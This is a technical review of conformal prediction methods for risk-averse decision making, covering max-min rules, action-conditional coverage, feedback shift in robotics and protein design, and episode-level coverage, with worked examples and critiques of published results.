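To maximize the average lower bound on utility, the max–min rule finds each action's worst utility over the outcomes in the prediction set and chooses the action whose worst utility is highest.

*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) uses the following utilities for decisions based on chest X-rays. ChatGPT generated the numbers, so they illustrate the method and have no clinical authority.

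| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If the set contains "normal" and "pneumonia", the worst utilities of the four actions are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the rule selects more tests, with a floor of 4. If the set contains only "COVID-19", it selects quarantine, with a floor of 10. With these numbers, every set of two or more conditions leads to more tests. The system therefore sends a patient home, prescribes antibiotics or imposes quarantine only when its set has one member, which makes it much like the system that defers to a doctor.

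Suppose the agent knows only the sets and that their marginal coverage is at least 1 − α, with α below 0.5. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the max–min rule then gives the highest average floor under the least favourable distribution consistent with that coverage.

The second, more surprising result is that an agent who knew the whole data distribution could do no better than apply the max–min rule to well-chosen sets. For any policy and floor that satisfy the probability requirement, let C(x) contain every outcome at which the action a(x) reaches the floor ν(x). These sets contain the true outcome exactly when the action reaches the floor, so their coverage is at least 1 − α. The worst utility of a(x) over C(x) is at least ν(x), so the max–min rule's floor is at least as high. Conversely, the max–min action reaches its floor whenever the set contains the true outcome. Optimising the sets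 is therefore equivalent to optimising the policy.

Both results apply to an agent who ignores how bad the worst 10% of outcomes are. Suppose a storm has a 5% chance of striking and would do 1,000 times as much damage as protection costs. At a 90% target, the prediction set can leave out the storm, and the max–min rule then leaves the site unprotected however large the damage. An agent who minimises average cost would protect the site whenever the damage exceeds 20 times the cost of protection.

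The guarantee on the floor is also marginal, so if operations are rare, the floor can hold for 90% of all decisions and still fail in most cases where the decision is to operate.

### A guarantee for each action

Zhu and colleagues address this weakness by requiring coverage of at least 1 − α within each group of cases that receives the same action, such as those sent home or those quarantined. The action a case receives depends on its prediction set, so changing the sets to fix coverage in one group moves cases into another.

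Their algorithm extends risk-averse calibration (RAC), the method of Kiyani and colleagues. Let θ(x, t) be the highest utility that some action reaches with probability t at input x, according to the model's predicted probabilities. RAC chooses t for each input by maximising θ(x, t) + βt, so the number β acts as a reward for coverage. It sets β on calibration data to reach the target on average. The new version, AC-RAC, has a separate reward λₐ for each action a:

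1. For each input and each t, find the action that attains θ(x, t).
2. Choose the t that maximises θ(x, t) + λₐ(t − (1 − α)), where a is the action belonging to that t. The set contains the outcomes at which this action has a utility of at least θ(x, t).
3. For each candidate label y, add the new case with label y to the calibration cases and fit all the λₐ together by minimising the pinball loss, as in the method of Gibbs and colleagues for groups fixed in advance.
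4. Keep y if it belongs to the set that its own fit produces.
5. Apply the max–min rule to the labels that remain.

For exchangeable data, the theorem states that coverage is at least 1 − α given each action. For independent data with continuous scores, it exceeds the target by at most

(number of actions)/((n + 1) · P(the action)).

With four actions, 2,000 calibration cases and an action taken 3% of the time, the upper bound on coverage is 6.7 percentage points above the target. For a 95% target, the bound is 101.7%, so it doesn't exclude any possible level of coverage.

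The published proof does not quite establish the theorem. The theorem refers to the max–min action for the final set, but the proof conditions on the action from the fit with the true label. The two actions can differ because the final set combines labels from several fits. With thousands of calibration cases, one added label barely changes the fit, so the two actions should usually agree, but the finite-sample guarantee for the action the system takes remains unproved.

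The main experiment used chest X-rays, the utilities above and a 95% target, with 4,234 test images.

| | RAC | AC-RAC |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 30.9% | 4.9% |
| Antibiotics | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Quarantine | 0% | 2.7% |
| More tests | 68.4% | 91.3% |
| Average set size (out of 4) | 3.25 | 3.37 |
| Critical errors | 3.99% | 0.35% |

Zhu and colleagues report that AC-RAC was the only method with valid coverage for every action. Its actions suggest that it is overly cautious, since it sent home less than a sixth as many patients as RAC and ordered tests for nine in ten. Zhu and colleagues argue that it is not, citing the small increase in set size. Ordering tests for everyone would guarantee a utility of at least 4, so much of the fall in critical errors (decisions with a highly adverse result) probably comes from this extra caution. In a separate test of one rare action, coverage was 92.7%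 with AC-RAC and 87.1% with RAC, both below the 95% target.

Two of RAC's reported figures also cannot both describe max–min choices from the same sets. With these utilities, the max–min rule can choose "no action" or "antibiotics" only if the set has at most one member. RAC chose one of these two actions for 31.6% of patients. The other patients' sets have at most four members, so the average set size can be at most 0.316 × 1 + 0.684 × 4 = 3.05, but the reported average is 3.25.

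### Adjusting the decision rule from its losses

A robot crossing a busy square does not need to know where every pedestrian will go, only whether one will cross its path. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore drop the prediction sets and adjust the decision rule itself. A single number λ controls how boldly the system acts, for example how fast a conveyor belt runs. After each step, the system observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1 and updates

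λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ),

where ε is the average loss the user accepts and η is the step size. Losses above ε make the system more cautious, and losses below it make the system bolder. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, this is the same kind of correction as in ACI.

The guarantee requires a safe setting λ_safe. If λ stays at or below this value for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps must be at most ε, whatever the data. The delay K allows for a robot that needs time to change course. Provided λ₁ is at least λ_safe − η, every sequence then satisfies, for t ≥ K,

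average loss over t steps ≤ ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

The proof sums the updates, as ACI's does, and relies on λ never falling below λ_safe − Kη, which holds because K steps in the safe range never lower it. With λ₁ − λ_safe = 1, η = 0.05 and K = 10, total losses can exceed the target by at most 30. If each collision counts as a loss of 1, the bound allows up to 30 more collisions than the user accepted.

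A safe setting always exists for prediction sets, because the set of all outcomes never misses, but one may not exist for actions. In the pedestrian simulations, people sometimes walked into a robot that had stopped because it had no clear path. The theorem assumes that some setting keeps losses low against every possible sequence, and engineering knowledge is needed to judge whether one does.

Lekeufack and colleagues placed a simulated robot in a recorded video of pedestrians on the Stanford campus and set a target average distance of two metres from the nearest person. With a large enough step size, their controller reached the goal in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. A planner that steered around ACI's prediction sets took 25 to 27 seconds and had a collision at every step size tested. It was delayed partly because a wrong forecast for a distant pedestrian enlarged all its sets,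 which blocked its path.

The guarantee does little to explain the absence of collisions, though, because average distance is a poor measure of the closest approach. A planner that ignored pedestrians kept an average distance of 4.1 metres, twice the target, and still had a collision.

In *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, Huriot and Sibai (2024) found the same gap when they applied the update to another robot controller in the Stanford videos. Their loss, between −0.5 and 0.5, measures how much looser the robot's safety constraint was than it would have been if the robot had known the pedestrians' true movements.

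| Target average loss | Actual average loss | Video frames in collision |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.395 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.187 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.008 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.201 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.401 | 18 |

The average loss came close to its target every time, but collisions did not rise steadily with the loss. Without any adjustment, the robot spent 14 frames in collision. Even with perfect predictions, it spent 13, because it could not follow its planned speeds exactly. Huriot and Sibai state that their method does not guarantee collision avoidance.

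Lekeufack and colleagues also give a version for calibration data collected in advance. It assumes that cases are exchangeable and that their losses never fall as λ rises. It uses the largest λ whose average calibration loss is at most ε − (1 − ε)/n, which keeps the expected loss on the next case at or below ε. With ε = 5% and n = 99 calibration cases, this limit is 4.04%. The method requires the loss each case would have had at other values of λ, which usually takes a simulator to compute.

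### Choosing sets for the losses they lead to

The goal is often a low average loss. The best response, which is the action with the lowest expected loss under the classifier's probabilities, can fail to achieve this when those probabilities are wrong. In a small example from *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (Wang, Zhou and Dobriban, 2026), a hazard would cause damage of 1, and protection costs 0.1. Subtracting the lowest possible cost for each outcome and dividing by 0.1 gives a loss of 1 for needless protection, 9 for a missed hazard, and 0 for the right choice. The best response protects whenever the forecast exceeds 10%. If the forecast is 0.15 and the true probability is 0.05, it protects at an expected loss of 0.95, while doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45.

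Their alternative starts from a robust loss that Wang and Dobriban had developed for data collected in advance. For a set C, an action a and a probability β that the outcome lies outside C, it is

L(C, a; β) = ℓ_in + β · max(ℓ_out − ℓ_in, 0),

where ℓ_in and ℓ_out are the largest losses of a inside and outside the set. For a non-empty set, this is the highest expected loss under any distribution that gives C a probability of at least 1 − β. With β = 0 it leads to the max–min rule. A positive β makes the rule take account of disasters outside the set. If C contains only "no hazard" and β = 0.1, doing nothing has a robust loss of 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and protection has a robust loss of 1, so the rule does nothing. If a missed hazard cost 999 instead of 9, it would protect.

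The difficulty online is that long-run coverage of 90% does not mean that today's set misses with probability 10%. Decision-aware online conformal prediction (DCP) therefore has a controller with two parts, an offset b that maintains coverage and a set of corrections to the classifier's probabilities. At each step, it does the following:

1. For each level β in a grid, form the set of labels whose scores are at most the 1 − β quantile of past scores plus b.
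2. Estimate the probability of each label outside each set by adding a learned correction to the classifier's probability.
3. Find the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss for each set, given these separate estimates.
4. Choose the level whose action appears cheapest, and use its set and action.
5. When the outcome arrives, raise b after a miss and lower it after a hit, as in ACI. Raise the correction for a label if it occurred outside the set more often than estimated, and lower it if it occurred less often.

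Step 4 can judge an action's loss by the classifier's probabilities or by the worst-case value from step 3. Using the probabilities carries over the classifier's errors, while the worst-case value can be too pessimistic. Wang and colleagues run both versions and choose between their actions at random, giving more weight to the version with lower past losses. If outcomes arrive immediately, the expected total loss is at most order √T above that of the better version on any sequence.

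DCP's long-run coverage converges to its target on every sequence, at the same rate as ACI's. The bound on losses is weaker because it depends on how accurately step 4 compares the actions. In the hazard example, the forecast is off by 0.1, so the general bound on excess loss is 2 × 9 × 0.1 = 1.8 per step, although the wrong action's loss is only 0.5 higher than the right one's. Evidence that DCP lowers losses has to come from experiments.

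### Sets or calibrated probabilities

If inaccurate probabilities cause the bad decisions, one could correct the probabilities instead of using prediction sets. A forecast is calibrated if, among all cases with the same forecast, each outcome occurs as often as predicted. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that calibrated forecasts are rigorously justified for agents who want the highest average utility. For such agents, choosing the action with the highest expected utility under the forecast does at least as well as any other rule for turning those forecasts into actions.

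Decision calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, is weaker than full calibration. It requires only that the losses computed from the forecasts match actual losses, on average, for a chosen class of decision problems. Noarov and colleagues developed a related online method for arbitrary sequences. For each action, its forecasts are nearly unbiased over the steps at which that action is the best response. Over the steps at which the system protects, for example, the average forecast is close to the frequency of the hazard, so the predicted losses of protecting and of doing nothing are both close to their actual averages. Protection had the lower predicted loss at each of these steps, so leaving them all unprotected would have reduced the average loss little, if at all. The same argument applies to the steps at which the system does nothing, so it has low swap regret. In the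 hazard example, forecasts of 0.15 before hazards that occur 5% of the time would not be nearly unbiased, and the method would lower them.

The two approaches provide different guarantees. Suppose a patient has an 89% chance of a normal X-ray and an 11% chance of pneumonia. Under the utilities above, sending the patient home has an expected utility of 8.9, against 4.3 for more tests, so the best response is to send the patient home. If the prediction set contains both conditions, the max–min rule selects more tests, which lowers expected utility by 4.6 points but avoids an 11% chance of a utility of zero. Unbiased forecasts do not guarantee such a minimum utility for a decision, and marginal coverage does not ensure a low average loss.

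Wang and colleagues compared both approaches on four streams of data in which the system learns the outcome whatever it does. The first covered price spikes in the South Australian electricity market, and the system decided whether to cut consumption. In the second, it decided which US consumer complaints to flag for review. The other two covered air pollution in Beijing and floods on the Mississippi at St. Louis, and in each the system chose among four levels of protection. Too little protection added nine times as much loss per unit as too much. The table gives average losses at a 90% coverage target.

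| Method | Electricity | Complaints | Beijing air | Floods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 0.094 | 0.244 | 2.852 | 0.834 |
| Best response with corrected action costs | 0.061 | 0.207 | 2.823 | 0.823 |
| Noarov and colleagues' method | 0.124 | 0.298 | 5.850 | 3.061 |
| The same, using the classifier's forecasts | 0.084 | 0.215 | 3.086 | 2.300 |
| ACI with the robust loss | 0.138 | 0.212 | 3.248 | 2.849 |
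| DCP | 0.055 | 0.202 | 2.749 | 0.769 |

DCP had the lowest loss on all four, with coverage between 89.9% and 90.0%. Noarov and colleagues' original method did badly, but it forecasts from past outcomes alone, without using the classifier's predictions. The closest competitor was a simple method that Wang and colleagues built, which adjusts the predicted loss of each action by its past errors. DCP's losses were 3% to 10% lower than this method's, but the difference was statistically clear only for electricity and complaints. When insufficient protection was penalized three times as heavily as excess protection, instead of nine times, both this method and the plain best response did slightly better than DCP on the Beijing data.

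The classifier's errors explain much of the gain. On the electricity data, it predicted spikes 4.2% of the time on average, but they occurred 1.8% of the time. Among complaints with a forecast between 10% and 15%, the event occurred in 5.2% of cases, close to the figures in the hazard example. DCP flagged 3.2% of these complaints, and the rival method flagged 18.9%.

The coverage target seems to have contributed little. Always predicting "no spike" would have covered about 98% of the electricity outcomes, so DCP could bring coverage down to 90% only by issuing sets that were bound to miss. Its sets contained 0.92 labels on average, so at least 8% were empty, and the robust loss has no worst-case interpretation for an empty set. When Wang and colleagues fixed the level at 10% instead of choosing it from a grid, losses rose on the Beijing data but changed by at most 3% elsewhere. Replacing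 the corrected probabilities in step 3 with the simpler robust loss raised losses in every setting, and adding those corrections to ACI's sets lowered ACI's losses in all 12 settings tested. Most of DCP's advantage over the other set-based methods therefore appears to come from correcting probabilities, which advocates of calibration recommend.

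## When decisions change the data that follow

Suppose a delivery robot calibrates its pedestrian forecasts on trips when it drove quickly. The 90% threshold is 0.5 metres, so the robot keeps an extra half-metre from every forecast position and slows down in crowds. Pedestrians who used to wait for it start to cross in front of it. The forecasts still assume that they will wait, so errors above 0.5 metres become more common and coverage drops below 90%. Recalibrating on the new trips may raise the threshold to 0.8 metres, but the robot then becomes even more cautious, and the pedestrians adapt again.

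The prediction sets shape the robot's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The policy then affects the situations and behaviour the robot meets next, which no longer match the calibration data. Unlike passive drift, this feedback shift comes from the system itself, so it is easier to handle if the designers know exactly how the system chooses actions.

### Known selection probabilities

The problem has an exact solution when past data influence only which input comes next, while the relation of outcome to input stays fixed. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift. Their main example is an engineer designing a protein, for instance one that glows brightly. The data arise in three steps:

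1. The engineer measures n proteins, whose sequences are independent draws from a distribution with density p.
2. These data D determine a new density p̃_D, usually through a model trained on D that favours sequences with high predicted brightness.
3. The new sequence comes from p̃_D, and nature determines its brightness in the same way as before.

To find the right threshold, imagine seeing all n + 1 cases in shuffled order and asking which was the designed one. For case i to be the designed one, the other n must have come from p, and case i from the density that those n cases would have produced. Dividing the probability of this by a factor that is the same for every i leaves

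vᵢ = p̃₋ᵢ(xᵢ)/p(xᵢ),

where p̃₋ᵢ is the density produced by all the cases except i. The chance that case i was the designed one is therefore its weight wᵢ = vᵢ/(v₁ + … + vₙ₊₁). The threshold is the 1 − α quantile of the scores under these weights, as in the weighted method for slow drift. Given the shuffled cases, the new score is at or below this threshold with probability at least 1 − α, and averaging over all possible collections of cases gives marginal coverage. If the engineer ignored the data and kept sampling from p, every weight would be 1/(n + 1), as in the ordinary rank argument.

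The new outcome is unknown, so for each candidate outcome the method recomputes the scores, as full conformal prediction does, and also the weights.

Suppose nine measured proteins have scores 1 to 9, the target is 80%, and the ratios v are the same for every candidate outcome. The ordinary threshold is the eighth score, 8. If the design procedure favours the kind of sequence the model predicts badly, the six proteins with the lowest scores might have v = 0.5, and the other three and the new protein v = 2. The ratios add up to 11. The eight lowest scores have 64% of the weight and all nine have 82%, so the threshold rises to 9. If the new protein had v = 3 instead, the total would be 12 and the nine measured proteins would have only 75% of the weight. No finite threshold would then reach 80%, so the set would contain every outcome, as it does whenever the new protein's weight exceeds α.

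Sets therefore tend to become infinite when a design procedure moves far from its data. In their experiments, Fannjiang and colleagues chose sequences with probability proportional to e^(λ × predicted brightness). With λ = 4, a sequence whose prediction is 0.5 higher is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to be chosen. With a larger λ, the chosen sequences have better predictions but receive more weight. A rule that always picked the highest prediction would be worse. Usually only the new sequence would rank first under a model trained on the others, so it would receive all the weight.

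The method requires the selection probabilities under both the original sampling and the design procedure. A protein engineer often knows both because they chose the two procedures. The method can require a lot of computation because each weight depends on what the engineer would have designed from a different dataset. With 96 measured proteins and a grid of 111 candidate outcomes, a direct calculation trains 97 × 111 = 10,767 models. For ridge regression and Gaussian processes, whose predictions are linear in the candidate outcome, 97 fits are enough. Setting aside calibration data reduces this to one fit. Once the training data are fixed, the calibration proteins and the new one are independent, and a single density ratio gives all the weights.

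### Many rounds of selection

When a laboratory repeatedly designs, measures and retrains, the shift in its data accumulates. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) defines this multistep shift. After n independent cases, each new input comes from a distribution that may depend on all earlier inputs and outcomes, while the distribution of the outcome given the input stays fixed.

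They start from a general formula. If f is the joint density of the cases in a given order, the weight of case i is

wᵢ = (sum of f over all orders that put case i last)/(sum of f over all orders).

This gives valid coverage for any joint distribution with a density f, but it requires knowing f and evaluating it for (n + 1)! orders of the data. In the multistep setting, f is a product of selection probabilities and outcome probabilities. The outcome probabilities are the same in every order and cancel, so only the selection probabilities are needed.

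The amount of computation still grows quickly. With 32 initial cases, the fifth round involves roughly 33 × 34 × 35 × 36 × 37 terms, or about 52 million. Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the selection probabilities from the last few rounds. Keeping two rounds reduces the count to about 1,300, but the theorem covers only the exact weights, not this approximation.

In a simulated protein-design test by Prinster and colleagues using ridge regression, the approximation kept coverage above the target in all five rounds, while ordinary conformal prediction and the one-step method of Fannjiang and colleagues fell below it in some rounds. With a neural network, keeping three or four rounds was enough to maintain coverage for ten rounds, but some intervals were infinite. An infinite interval is valid but contains every outcome, so the result is more limited than the paper's title suggests.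 Limiting how strongly the system could favour particular inputs made the intervals finite again and maintained coverage. The more strongly a system favours particular inputs, the less relevant its old data become, a trade-off that Prinster and colleagues call the control-consistency dilemma.

### When other agents react

Weighting rarely helps the delivery robot, because a new plan is usually a path that the robot never drove during calibration. Treating the path as part of the input would keep pedestrians' responses to a given path fixed, but the new path's probability under the old policy would usually be zero, leaving the ratio undefined. Methods for this setting instead limit how much other agents can change their behaviour when the robot changes its own.

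Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, study a car that plans a whole trip in advance, drives it many times and then replans. The score of a trip is the largest distance between a pedestrian's forecast and actual positions. The car must stay clear of a tube of radius r around the forecast path. If the car's plan changes while the pedestrian's intentions stay the same, they assume that the pedestrian's path moves by at most β times the largest change in any control input. The score can rise by no more than that. If qⱼ is the threshold calibrated under the current plan πⱼ, the next radius must satisfy

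rⱼ₊₁ ≥ qⱼ + β‖πⱼ₊₁ − πⱼ‖.

The new plan itself depends on the new radius. If the plan changes by at most L per metre of radius, and κ = βL is below 1, the smallest radius sure to satisfy the condition when qⱼ ≤ rⱼ is

rⱼ₊₁ = (qⱼ + κrⱼ)/(1 + κ).

With a current radius of 2 metres, a calibrated threshold of 1 metre and κ = 0.25, the next radius is 1.2 metres. The 0.2 metres added to the threshold allows for the pedestrian's reaction to the radius shrinking by 0.8 metres.

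After each update, coverage holds with confidence 1 − δ over the calibration trips, provided that the initial radius was safe and β is a true upper bound. β can be estimated from data, but the theorem then no longer applies. The confidence applies to each update separately, so with δ = 5%, the theorem does not rule out an unsafe radius somewhere in a series of 20 updates.

In a simulation with a 90% target and 1,000 trips per update, the radius shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78 and coverage stayed on target. With recalibration but no allowance for reactions, coverage of the pedestrian's path fell to near zero in the early rounds before recovering. A single calibration gave a radius of about 0.54 and coverage near zero. These misses were not necessarily collisions, because the simulated pedestrians moved away from the car.

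A second test, with one quadcopter flying among five others, is weaker evidence for the allowance. The radius fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre with coverage above 90%, but no collisions occurred under any method, even those without the allowance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned to fly among collision-averse neighbours and so reacted little. They also set κ to 0.6 in this test, although their proof that the radius converges requires κ below 1/3.

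*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the idea to teams of robots that calibrate by exchanging messages with their neighbours. Each class of robot has its own safety margin, and each mission yields one score per class, such as the largest error among its robots. Robots on the same mission affect one another, so the number of missions determines the calibration size. When the margins change, the score for class c rises by at most κ_c times the distance between the old and new margins. Each new margin must be at least the calibrated threshold plus this possible rise. Coverage then holds for each class after every update, again with a chosen confidence.

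In their payload test, three light and three heavy drones shared a load. The equations of motion gave κ of about 0.106 for the light drones and 0.324 for the heavy ones. After five updates with 500 missions each, coverage was 99.93% for the light drones and 96.11% for the heavy ones, against a 90% target. The margin had fallen from 1.5 to 0.159 newtons for the light drones, but only to 1.481 newtons for the heavy ones.

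In a formation-control test, κ was 9.4 for ground vehicles and 10.3 for drones. With κ this large, raising a margin by 0.1 could raise the errors by about 1, so the algorithm can shrink the margin slowly but can't increase it in response to larger errors. If errors exceed the current margin, the algorithm has to return to its cautious initial margins, which it assumes are safe. Coverage stayed above 90%, but without the allowance for reactions, it fell below the target and there were more collisions.

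### Waiting for behaviour to settle

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) aim for a fixed point, a threshold that stays the same when it is recalibrated on trips the robot made using it. They assume that changing the threshold by one unit moves the distribution of trips by at most L₁, and that moving the distribution by one unit changes the calibrated threshold by at most L₂. They measure changes in the distribution by Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which trips must change to turn one distribution into the other. If L₁L₂ is below 1, each round of driving and recalibrating multiplies the gap between the threshold and the fixed point by at most L₁L₂. The algorithm moves the threshold only part of the way in each round, to keep changes gradual.

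The target coverage applies at the fixed point, not after each update. In the two-agent test below, the version that also retrained its predictor missed 16% of positions after the first round, slightly above the 15% limit, and 5.9% after the second.

The assumption about L₂ is also stronger than it looks. Suppose forecasts are exact on 90% of trips and off by 1 metre on the rest, so the 90% threshold is zero. If forecasts for another 1% of trips become wrong by 1 metre, the errors change by only 1 centimetre on average, but the threshold jumps to 1 metre, so L₂ would have to be at least 100.

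Binny and Dixit compared four controllers on simulated trips. A trip succeeded if the robot reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision. Only one agent used prediction sets in the two-agent test, while all three did in the three-agent test.

| Controller | Collisions, two agents | Success, two agents | Collisions, three agents | Success, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction sets | 43% | 57% | 35.2% | 24.5% |
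| Calibrated once | 0% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated over four rounds | 0.5% | 96.5% | 1% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated and retrained | 1.5% | 97% | 0% | 97% |

Calibrating only once made the sets too large with two agents. They missed only 0.3% of positions, and the robot was so cautious that it sometimes got stuck. With three agents, the sets were too small and missed 40.4% of positions, against a limit of 10%. Recalibrating without retraining lowered this to 11%, but the thresholds began to move again when Binny and Dixit ran further rounds. The fixed point was therefore unstable, even though the algorithm had already met its stopping rule for convergence. Retraining lowered the miss rate to 7.1%.

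Searching for a fixed point makes sense in a simulator or on a test track, where misses during the search do little harm. On a public road, each intermediate policy needs its own guarantee, which requires a reliable bound on how strongly people react.

### Outcomes of actions not taken

The robot can observe how pedestrians respond to its new policy, but a clinic choosing between two drugs sees only the outcome of the drug it gives. Y(a) denotes the outcome a patient would have under action a.

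One approach is to build a separate set C(x, a) for each action and require each to contain Y(a) for 90% of patients. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) explains why this is not enough when the sets determine the action. Suppose the set for drug A is wrongly optimistic for 10% of patients and the set for drug B for a different 10%. The max–min rule, which picks the action with the best worst case, would tend to give these patients the drug whose set is wrong. Coverage of the outcomes that occur could then be as low as 80%.

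They propose policy-coupled coverage instead,

P(Y(π(X)) ∈ C(X, π(X))) ≥ 1 − α,

where π is the max–min rule applied to these same sets. The requirement is circular, since changing the sets to fix coverage can change the actions. Their method breaks the circle by settling the policy before the final calibration:

1. Split the records of past decisions into three parts. On the first, train a model of the outcome for each action.
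2. On the second, choose how cautious the sets should be for their estimated coverage to reach the target. This determines an action for every input, and the policy is now fixed.
3. On the third, keep only the cases in which the recorded action matches the policy's. Weight each by 1/π₀(a | x), where π₀(a | x) is the probability with which the past decision-maker chose that action for that input.
4. Adjust the utility floors until the kept cases that reach their floor have at least a share 1 − α of the total weight, including the new case's weight in the total.
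5. Give the chosen action a set whose worst utility is at least as high as any other action's, so that the max–min rule still selects it.

The weights correct for the kept cases over-representing patients for whom the past decision-maker often agreed with the new policy. The theorem gives finite-sample coverage if these past probabilities are known and new patients come from the same population as the old ones. The guarantee therefore allows for an action's effect on the patient's own outcome, but not for a treatment policy that attracts different patients later. Rare actions require more data here too. If past doctors gave a drug to one in four patients like the new one, the new patient's weight is 4, and a 90% target requires kept cases with a total weight of at least 36.

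Zheng and Jin tested the method on a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, in which a random two-thirds received an email. The outcome was whether a customer visited the website. Randomising the emails let Zheng and Jin estimate coverage under a new policy without bias. Coverage stayed close to the target for accepted miss rates from 2% to 20%. The method of Kiyani and colleagues, which treats the outcome as independent of the action, covered more than necessary and gave a lower utility guarantee.

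Part of the gain came from sending more emails when the accepted miss rate was high. For customers who were emailed, the prediction set was almost always "visit", which is wrong whenever the customer does not visit. Zhu and colleagues sought a separate guarantee for each action. Policy-coupled coverage does not provide one, so this set could be wrong for most emailed customers, as long as few customers are emailed.

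### Long-run coverage under feedback

ACI needs no model of how its sets affect later data, because its long-run bound holds for every sequence of outcomes, including one produced by pedestrians who react to each set.

The guarantee provides little assurance about any particular stage of the process. Prinster and colleagues included ACI in tests of active learning, which repeatedly collects the outcome at the input where a model is most uncertain. ACI's coverage fell below the target during the 70 rounds, while their weighted method stayed on target. This is compatible with ACI's bound, which for a 90% target and a step size of 0.005 allows about 28 misses in 70 steps, compared with seven at 90% coverage. If one miss can lead to a fatal collision, later hits cannot make up for it, and the collision may end the sequence.

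*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies ACI and its long-run guarantee to robot safety. The robot has one policy for completing its task and a learned backup policy for staying safe. A learned function estimates how safe each action is. After every step, the robot computes an updated estimate from what it observed next, and the score is the amount by which the first estimate exceeded the updated one. ACI uses past scores to set a safety margin. A safety filter subtracts this margin from the estimated safety of the next task action and switches to the backup if the result is too low.

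In two simulated navigation tasks, the filter led to fewer safety violations than a fixed switching threshold, especially in conditions unlike the training data. In the long run, task actions break the learned safety constraint on at most a fraction α of all steps. Huriot and colleagues also conclude that at least 1 − α of the steps using the task policy satisfy the constraint, but this does not follow from the limit on all steps. If α is 10% and the task policy is in control on 20% of steps, half of those steps could break the constraint and the violations would still make up only 10% of all steps.

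Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft and do not assume the backup is safe. After enough misses, the margin becomes infinite and the backup takes over. The next step then automatically counts as a hit, even if the backup steers the robot into an obstacle.

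## From single steps to whole episodes

A delivery robot forecasts pedestrians' positions many times on each trip, and one bad forecast can cause a collision. Its owner therefore cares about coverage over whole episodes, meaning complete runs of a task.

Suppose an episode has ten steps, and the set at each step has 95% marginal coverage. Episodes then contain half a miss on average, but the share with no misses depends on how the misses are distributed across episodes. If no episode has more than one miss, 50% of episodes have none. If misses at different steps are independent, the share is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If misses always coincide, 5% of episodes miss at all ten steps and the other 95% never miss.

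### The union bound

The probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the miss probabilities at the individual steps. This union bound holds however the steps depend on one another. A designer who wants all ten steps of an episode covered with 90% probability can therefore set the coverage at each step to 99%.

Covering whole episodes requires more calibration data. Each calibration episode supplies one score for a given step, so 99% coverage at that step requires at least 99 episodes. Over 50 steps, each step needs 99.8% coverage, which requires at least 499 episodes. Pooling scores from different steps does not reduce this requirement, because scores from the same episode depend on each other, like several images of one patient.

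The intervals can also be wider than necessary. The excess is small if misses are independent, since ten steps at 99% then give 90.4% coverage per episode, close to the 90% that the union bound guarantees. It is much larger if misses tend to coincide. With normal errors, 99% coverage at each step takes intervals of ±2.58 standard deviations, but ±1.64 would be enough for 90% coverage per episode if the errors at all ten steps always rose and fell together.

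### One score per episode

The alternative is to treat the whole episode as a single case:

1. On separate data, estimate the typical size σₜ of the error at each step t.
2. For each of n calibration episodes, divide the error at every step by σₜ and keep the largest result as the episode's score.
3. Take the k-th smallest of these n scores as the threshold q, with k as in split conformal prediction.
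4. In a new episode, let the set at step t contain every outcome whose error is at most qσₜ.

The new episode contains a miss exactly when its largest scaled error exceeds q. If the episodes are exchangeable, the rank argument shows that this happens with probability at most α, however the steps within an episode depend on each other. The number of episodes needed for a finite threshold no longer depends on the number of steps, and nine are enough at a 90% target. The sets can also be used in real time, because the set at step t depends only on q, σₜ and the current forecast.

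Scaling matters when some steps are harder to predict than others. If the typical error is 0.1 metres one second ahead and 1 metre ten seconds ahead, the largest unscaled error nearly always comes from the end of the forecast, and the robot has to keep metres away from people whose next step it can predict well. With scaling and q = 2, the radius is 0.2 metres at one second and 2 metres at ten. Estimating σₜ from the calibration episodes would break exchangeability, because those episodes would influence the scale and the new episode would not.

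The episodes must also come from the same policy and from tasks drawn from the same distribution. The first condition is hard to meet when a robot uses its prediction sets to steer, because a new threshold changes the policy. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, who also scored each trip by its largest error, added a margin to account for this change.

### Robots that ask for help

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) found a way to use the sets without changing the situations the robot meets. Their system, KnowNo, was an early use of conformal prediction with a language model that plans a robot's actions. For example, if the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, it should ask which one.

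At each step, the language model lists four possible actions, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a probability to each of the five. The score of an option is 1 minus its probability. An episode's score is the largest score of a correct action over its steps. The scores are not scaled because probabilities at different steps are already on the same scale. If the prediction set contains only one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

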